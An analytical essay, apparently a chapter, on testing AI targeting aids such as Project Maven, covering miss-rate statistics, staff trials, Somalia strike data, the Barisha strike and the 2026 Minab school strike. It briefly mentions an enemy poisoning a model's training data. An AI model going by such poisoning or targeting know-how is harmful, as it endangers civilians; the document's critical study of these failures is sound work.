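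The lawyers who conduct a review need a good grasp of the technology, but they depend on tests run by other people, and Goussac and Liivoja point out that the company that built the software often holds the data. The company may also update the model after the review, and it is hard to say how large a change requires another review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". The lawyers may have no test results to review for protected objects, since US policy doesn't require anyone to test whether an aid recognises a protected emblem.

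### How many trials a rare miss needs

As with the emblem tests, a perfect score on 300 protected objects shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1 percent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). It can't show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, because an aid that missed one object in 200 would still get a perfect score about 22 percent of the time.

With no misses in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. To support a limit of 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A single miss raises the number needed for a 1 percent limit from 300 to about 475, and two misses raise it to about 630. Testers also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because if they keep adding pictures until the result looks good, the stated confidence is too high.

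Whether a miss rate of 1 percent is good enough depends on how many targets the aid will check. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, with help from Maven, and 13,000 within a month. If an aid checked 13,000 proposed targets a month and 2 percent of them were protected, 260 protected objects would pass through it each month. It would miss two or three of them a month at a miss rate of 1 percent, and about one every four months at 0.1 percent.

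The arithmetic requires independent trials, which a test can easily fail to provide. Three hundred frames from one drone video of one hospital are closer to a single trial than to 300. When testers repeat a trial after an update, they can reuse the same pictures only if the developers haven't used them to adjust the model.

### Testing in conditions like those of use

A miss rate also applies only to the kinds of object, place and weather in the trial. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may rarely jam in a laboratory or a temperate forest but often jam in a sandy desert. It argues that testers should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task when used by a particular user, since no single score covers every use.

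The mix of protected objects in a trial matters as much as the weather. A trial might include 297 marked hospitals and three converted buildings like the clinic in the old barracks. If the aid never misses a marked hospital but misses 40 percent of converted buildings, it has a 22 percent chance (0.6^3) of recognising all three converted buildings, and therefore all 300 objects. In a city where half the protected sites are converted buildings, the same aid would miss one protected site in five. To support a claim that the aid misses no more than 1 percent of converted buildings, testers need about 300 converted buildings in the trial.

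Maven's history suggests that the effect can be large. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept, reports that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. Some failures won't show up even in realistic trials. Goussac and Liivoja give the example of a model trained on data manipulated by an enemy, which may classify everything correctly until it meets the case the enemy prepared.

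To limit the danger, CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, recommends using autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water or in air defence, and moving to harder settings as forces learn. This is a sensible way to find mechanical faults and train crews. But a weapon that has spent two years hunting submarines has not operated near clinics, so its record gives no grounds for trusting it in a town.

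### Comparing people with and without the aid

Even a well-tested aid has to improve on what the staff would have done without it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues for comparing people who use the new system with people who use the ordinary one, rather than comparing a machine's score with a person's, because a competent user can make up for a system's weaknesses and a poor one can waste its strengths.

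A force could run such a trial with past target folders, using those for which later investigation had established which targets were protected. The organisers would randomly assign real targeting staff to review the folders with or without the aid, then count how many attacks on protected objects each group approved and how many lawful attacks it wrongly rejected.

The organisers should split the results by what the aid did in each case, because an overall average could hide two problems. If staff with the aid approve more attacks on protected objects that it failed to flag than staff without it do, they are treating the absence of a flag as clearance to attack. If they reject many correct flags, the warnings are unconvincing or too frequent. A third group could record its own judgement before seeing the aid's output. The West Point experiment could not compare that arrangement with any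 other.

If both groups get 12 minutes per folder, the trial shows how the aid affects decisions at a fixed pace. In practice, a headquarters may use the aid to process more folders, so the number of mistaken approvals per shift may rise even if the number per folder falls. Some groups should therefore work full shifts and handle as many targets as their commander would expect.

Such a trial would be large. Suppose staff working alone approve attacks on 10 percent of the protected objects they see, and the aid would halve that. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organisers need about 435 protected objects in each group. If 2 percent of folders contain one, each group must review about 21,750 folders, which takes 4,350 hours at 12 minutes each. Making 10 percent of the folders protected cuts this to 870 hours. But reviewers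 who meet a protected object every two hours will probably be more alert than those who meet one every ten. A force could run the main trial with the richer mix and check the result in a smaller one at the realistic rate. (Both figures are somewhat low, because one reviewer's decisions resemble each other.)

### The case for judging by outcomes

CNA argues that debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on whether a person makes the final decision to fire, and that states should judge weapons by whether they reduce mistaken attacks. It bases this argument on errors that occurred when people did make that decision. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent.

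In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post that had been attacked every day that week saw four people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge, one of them with what looked like a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack on them killed one and wounded four. In Uruzgan in February 2010, a drone crew followed a convoy for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts watching the same video noticed children and told the crew, but the troops on the ground, who had to decide on the attack, never heard about the children. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

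Better recognition might have helped in Kunar. In Uruzgan, someone did recognise the children, but the people who needed that information did not receive it. If misidentification accounted for half the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, an aid that eliminated it would still have left the other half, most of which came from attacks on valid targets.

CNA therefore wants safeguards across the whole targeting process. After an incident at Bala Baluk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. It studied normal daily life in an area before acting, so that troops were less likely to mistake it for a threat, and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, and its missions did not appear to suffer. Orders issued in 2007 and 2008 had not stopped the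 worst incidents, so the existence of a rule was weak evidence that it worked.

This evidence is encouraging, but it can't isolate a cause, because the force changed its planning, guidance and training at about the same time and CNA compares the period before with the period after. None of the changes depended on AI, so the evidence supports the general idea of catching mistakes early more than any particular piece of software.

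CNA found that in Afghanistan, the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, although many people had expected drones to be unusually precise. CNA attributes the gap to complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and thinks that confidence in the drones' sensors led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. Differences in the missions drones flew may explain part of the gap, but nobody could have predicted it by testing the drones' cameras.

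Evidence from outcomes arrives only after people have died, so a force needs trials of recognition and decisions to judge whether to use an aid for the first time. It also needs to define which outcomes count. When the US-led coalition bombed a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, nobody reported civilian deaths from the strike, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and an estimated 200,000 people lost their safe water supply. Counting only mistaken strikes or direct deaths would miss that harm.

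### Somalia before and after Maven

The Airwars and Intercept investigation of November 2026 appears to be the only published attempt to measure harm before and after a targeting aid arrived. It found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there, which it dates to December 2017, following the journalist Katrina Manson. The figures come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is calculated from them.

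| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike.

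The change in the rate per strike is weak evidence. The two rates are one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

Policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, according to The Intercept (2020). This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

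It is also unclear how much the military used Maven in Somalia. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven aided, and Manson reported that analysts there soon stopped using its flickering detections. If they ignored it for much of the second period, the comparison shows little about the software.

Data collection methods may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived version of its database, credits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism with gathering much of the pre-2019 data. The archive estimates that US actions since 2007 killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars considered the reporting fair. The minimum totals in the 2026 analysis add up to 104 for just four years, more than the archive's lower figure for the whole campaign. The new analysis must therefore include weaker reports or later revisions. Official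 figures, on the other hand, may be too low. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

Shabibi is right that the record doesn't support claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but it doesn't show that Maven made them more dangerous either. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no data. A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months, but only the military has the records to do this.

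### The Barisha strike, 2019

Researchers can link Maven to one strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

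A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack blew off his right arm and killed both friends. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The military opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

This detection would count as a success in a test of recognition, because there was a vehicle and the software found it. Nothing in the public account suggests that Maven identified the occupants as fighters. The commander made that judgement, though without the detection there might have been no attack to approve. If Barakat's account is true, more sensitive software led to two civilian deaths, whereas if the military's is true, the detection helped to protect its troops. An aid that finds more vehicles needs to be matched by an equally good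 way of finding out who is in them, which the miss rate for vehicles doesn't measure.

### More strikes, fewer mistakes per strike

The Somalia figures also raise the problem that, even with an aid that works well, the number of mistaken strikes can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose a force carries out 250 strikes in a month and 2 percent hit the wrong target, which makes five mistaken strikes. It then adopts an aid that halves the error rate but lets the staff approve four times as many targets. One percent of 1,000 strikes is ten, so the number of mistaken strikes doubles. To keep the total at five, the force would have to cut its error rate to 0.5 percent.

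Both numbers are correct, so a vendor can truthfully report the error rate while a humanitarian organisation truthfully reports the total. The error rate measures how carefully the force handles each target. The total measures how much harm civilians face, so it is the right number for testing a claim that an aid makes accidental attacks rarer in a war.

The extra 750 strikes could shorten the war and so save lives, as a commander might argue, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The war was still going on almost nine months after the first strikes on Iran.

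Measuring either number depends on records that are getting worse in some places. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon's report to Congress on that year leaves dozens of victims unaccounted for, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026). In the report, the Pentagon does accept that two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026), which is more than the minimum civilian death toll for all 217 strikes in the Somalia analysis. Because one or two disasters can dominate a death toll, a force should count mistaken strikes as well as deaths.

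To detect a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 percent with the same statistical power as in the staff trial, investigators would need to examine about 2,300 strikes from before the change and 2,300 from after it. They would have to choose the strikes at random rather than rely on complaints and press reports, which come mainly from places where witnesses survive and have a telephone signal. A campaign the size of Iran's has enough strikes for this test, but one the size of Somalia's does not. The force would also have to record which strikes used the aid and send someone to find out what each one hit.

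## The Minab school strike, step by step

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US targeting records still listed the building as military. Of the public cases, this one most resembles the clinic in the old barracks.

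Half an hour or less before the attack, the school had told parents that it was closing because of the war, and teachers were waiting with the children until someone collected them. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the yard when the first missile hit, at about 11:16. She or he says the second came less than a minute later. Nobody on the ground had time to raise an alarm, whereas the firing at Kunduz went on for half an hour, long enough for phone calls to reach someone who could stop it.

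Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. In April, the local prosecutor lowered an earlier figure of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. In July, CNN was still citing Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, perhaps because someone had mistaken the earlier total for the number of children. The school taught both boys and girls, although many reports call it a girls' school, and 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

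### What outsiders can confirm

A video from Iran's Mehr News Agency shows a cruise missile hitting the naval base while smoke rises from the school. The research group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States uses in this war, according to The Intercept (2026). Satellite images taken after the attack show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. That pattern suggests a planned attack on a whole compound that included the school, rather than a stray missile.

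President Trump first blamed Iran. By June he was saying that "nobody did that on purpose", according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has denied that American munitions caused the damage in 38 other reported cases at Iranian schools and health facilities, but Airwars notes that his denial did not cover Minab.

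Almost everything known about the decisions that led to the strike comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. They agree that the targeting data were old. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators held the United States responsible and that outdated data might explain the mistake. But anonymous officials may want to shift blame to another agency or to a supplier, and several of the news reports could rely on the same few sources.

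### A school in the target records

The physical changes at the site are among the best-documented parts of the story because anyone can buy satellite images of it. According to a New York Times analysis reported by Futurism, a fence separated the school from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 found that the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website. Bloomberg's findings are taken from a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration.

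The American records did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) labelled the building a target and passed it to CENTCOM, according to Gizmodo, citing the New York Times. If the separation was complete by 2017, the entry had been wrong for about nine years, longer than the seven years in the earlier calculation of how records age.

The no-strike list could not have stopped this attack unless the school was on it, and no public account suggests that it was. If it wasn't, neither a strict block on attacking listed places nor more time to search the list would have helped. A recognition model might have done better, since a football pitch and playground markings help distinguish a school from a barracks, but someone would have had to run it on places already labelled military. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report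 for the news site Semafor, the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was a known, fixed site.

### The analyst's note

In 2019 an intelligence analyst recognised the school and recorded the changes at the site in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Bloomberg's September investigation also describes the analyst's note, but Bloomberg seems to have done the reporting behind the Los Angeles Times article too, so this is weaker confirmation than a separate source would provide.

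The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), through which commands also nominate places for the no-strike list. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Outdated information was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The DIA is replacing MIDB with an automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of its analysts.

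A better recogniser would probably have produced a second note that went unread, like the analyst's. Reviewers with more time would have found the analyst's note only if they could search the tool that held it. A blocking rule could have worked if it suspended any target whose recorded function a credible report contradicted, until someone resolved the contradiction. The rule would also have required a way to get the report into the target database. MARS may eventually provide one, but a command could adopt the rule before then if it had someone transfer reports by hand.

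Commanders could also have asked for vetting, an optional review by intelligence agencies outside the command. It is unclear whether CENTCOM did, though a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting before strikes on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. Vetting might not have been fully independent. If the DIA had supplied the label, a DIA reviewer who looked up the building in MIDB would have found a record that matched the target folder. Only a reviewer who went back to the images or knew about the 2019 note would have found the mistake.

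### The warnings about old intelligence

The most serious allegation is in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. It says senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources say the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. No named official has confirmed the allegation.

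If the account is accurate, the warnings identified the right problem without any image recognition, using little more than the age of the information. Public reports don't give the number of targets that carried such a warning, so it is hard to judge the commanders' decision. If there were ten, checking them would have taken an afternoon. If there were several hundred, commanders could have learned from the warnings that their records were poor, but not which building had children in it. A recognition model could have helped to sort a long list by putting places with playgrounds at the top.

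A block on stale entries would have suited Minab well because the building could not move. The need for surprise in a first strike is a strong reason not to delay hitting a missile launcher. It is a weaker reason to hit a building whose use nobody had confirmed for years, even if people and equipment could leave the naval base. By July, according to sources that O'Connor cites from Axios, Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The campaign still had plenty of time when it ran short of targets, so postponing the doubtful ones by a few days would have done it little harm.

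However, senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings, and they could presumably have lifted a block too. The block would have held only if lifting it also required approval from someone who was not under pressure to produce a target list that week.

The warnings also bear on guilt. A commander who dismisses a warning about old data knows that the target may have changed, but doesn't know that it is now a school. That could help show a breach of the duty to verify, and perhaps recklessness, but it falls short of the knowledge that the Rome Statute generally requires. Erfan reports that the UN considers the strike a likely war crime. To establish that a particular person committed one, investigators would need to find out what each warning said, who saw it and what else that person knew.

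### A thousand targets in a day

Former military officials told Albergotti how a fixed site like the Minab compound would normally reach the strike plan. CENTCOM keeps a target list that the United States has built up over decades and that military lawyers review. People check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images. The officials were describing common practice rather than what they had seen happen at Minab, and it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison there.

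The order of these steps is a weakness because the software that is good at finding changes runs only after a person has noticed one. A headquarters that ran the comparison on every fixed target first could direct its reviewers to the places that had changed. At Minab the new walls and entrances were visible from above, so existing software might well have detected them.

Newer images alone might not have been enough to prevent the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If accurate, that dates it to about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared. The figure may be rough, or may refer to the images behind the original label. But reviewers may have looked at a picture of a school and seen a naval facility because the record led them to expect one. The 2015 no-strike instruction also called for images no more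 than 90 days old when estimating collateral damage. If that rule still applied and the staff followed it, they also had a recent picture, and used it to look for civilians around the building without recognizing the building as a school.

Reviewers were also short of time. Forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days, based on White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. On the first day they struck more than 1,000, roughly three times that average, before any wartime reconnaissance had informed the records. Bloomberg's sources say staff had drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

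A little more review time would very probably have saved this school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, so an internet search of a few minutes could have raised doubts about the target. But Minab was an easy case. A clinic that had moved into an unmarked house a month earlier would have had no playground and perhaps no website, and reviewers could have spent an hour on it without finding any sign of it.

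### The civilian-protection staff

A plan the Pentagon adopted in 2022 expanded its work on civilian harm and gave commands staff whose job was to ask who might be living, working or studying at a target. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled most of these units. Bloomberg reported that their staff fell by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. These figures rest partly on unnamed officials, but they are consistent with Hegseth's promise, at a press conference two days after the strike, of an air campaign with "No stupid rules of engagement".

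At 12 minutes per target, ten people working ten-hour days could check 1,000 targets in two days, just within the usual period for a final check. One person would need 20 days. So the cuts could have determined whether anyone outside the targeting staff looked at the school.

That doesn't prove the old team would have caught the mistake. Its members might never have received the full list, and the team was never tested at this pace. It might have been more useful months earlier, looking for schools and clinics near Iranian bases and nominating them for the no-strike list. The school would then have had an entry for the list checks and blocks to find. Without one, they were useless at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

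### Was AI to blame?

In the first weeks, officials who spoke to journalists mostly doubted that AI had caused the strike. Gizmodo and Futurism cite New York Times reports in which officials called AI an "unlikely" cause and blamed human error. CENTCOM declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error because it can take in far more public information than an analyst can.

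Bloomberg's account in September was less favourable to the software. Officials involved in the unreleased investigation told its reporters that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, is overstated because the article describes AI as one of three failures.

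The two accounts are compatible. American records labelled the school as military long before the war, and nobody has produced evidence that software caused that error. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude's role as scanning and summarising documents. Neither shows whether Claude or any other part of Maven proposed the school. But people can rely too much on software even when it did not cause the original error. If staff believed that Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves, which would be automation bias by omission.

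Maven was in use and did not catch the error, though Albergotti's argument about what AI *could* have done is reasonable. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. These additions don't prove that Maven malfunctioned at Minab, but they suggest that such a check was feasible and that neither Palantir nor its customer had added it before the war. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. No public test shows how often the new functions catch a mislabelled school.

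CNN's and Bloomberg's reports are harder to reconcile on one point. If databases already contained warnings that the intelligence was old, staff should not have needed Maven to flag it. Perhaps the warnings appeared in databases that Maven's users did not open, or the commanders who saw them were not the people preparing the targets. Each explanation would require a different fix, and only the full investigation could show which is right.

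### The unreleased investigation

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, according to Cohen, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike and suspected that leaders feared an embarrassing result. A US official said instead that the separate investigation opened in March was meant to replace the third stage.

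The general leading that investigation submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper said on 19 May that the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of the inquiry. In July an official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed because failures going back years needed further examination. Trump said the same month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections, according to O'Connor, and no release had come to light by early December.

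Members of Congress have tried to force publication. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a clause to the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds to 25 percent until the committee received the Minab investigation and those into three strikes in Yemen. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a further demand on 13 July. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July over the war, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Whether the travel clause will survive is unclear.

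On 10 November Thomas Massie, a Republican representative, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One cites Minab and accuses Hegseth of ignoring laws that require US forces to minimise civilian casualties, according to Reuters' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). Hegseth denies wrongdoing, and Trump has promised to stand by him. PBS News' *Rep. Garcia says voters gave Democrats a mandate to pursue accountability* (2026) reports that Democrats are set to take control of the House and plan more investigations. That makes the findings more likely to become public in 2027.

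The travel clause and the impeachment article deal with disclosure and blame. Neither would connect the analysts' tools to MIDB or stop a commander from approving a target whose label is nine years old. The secrecy may also have done harm during the war. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while other commanders went on choosing targets in Iran.
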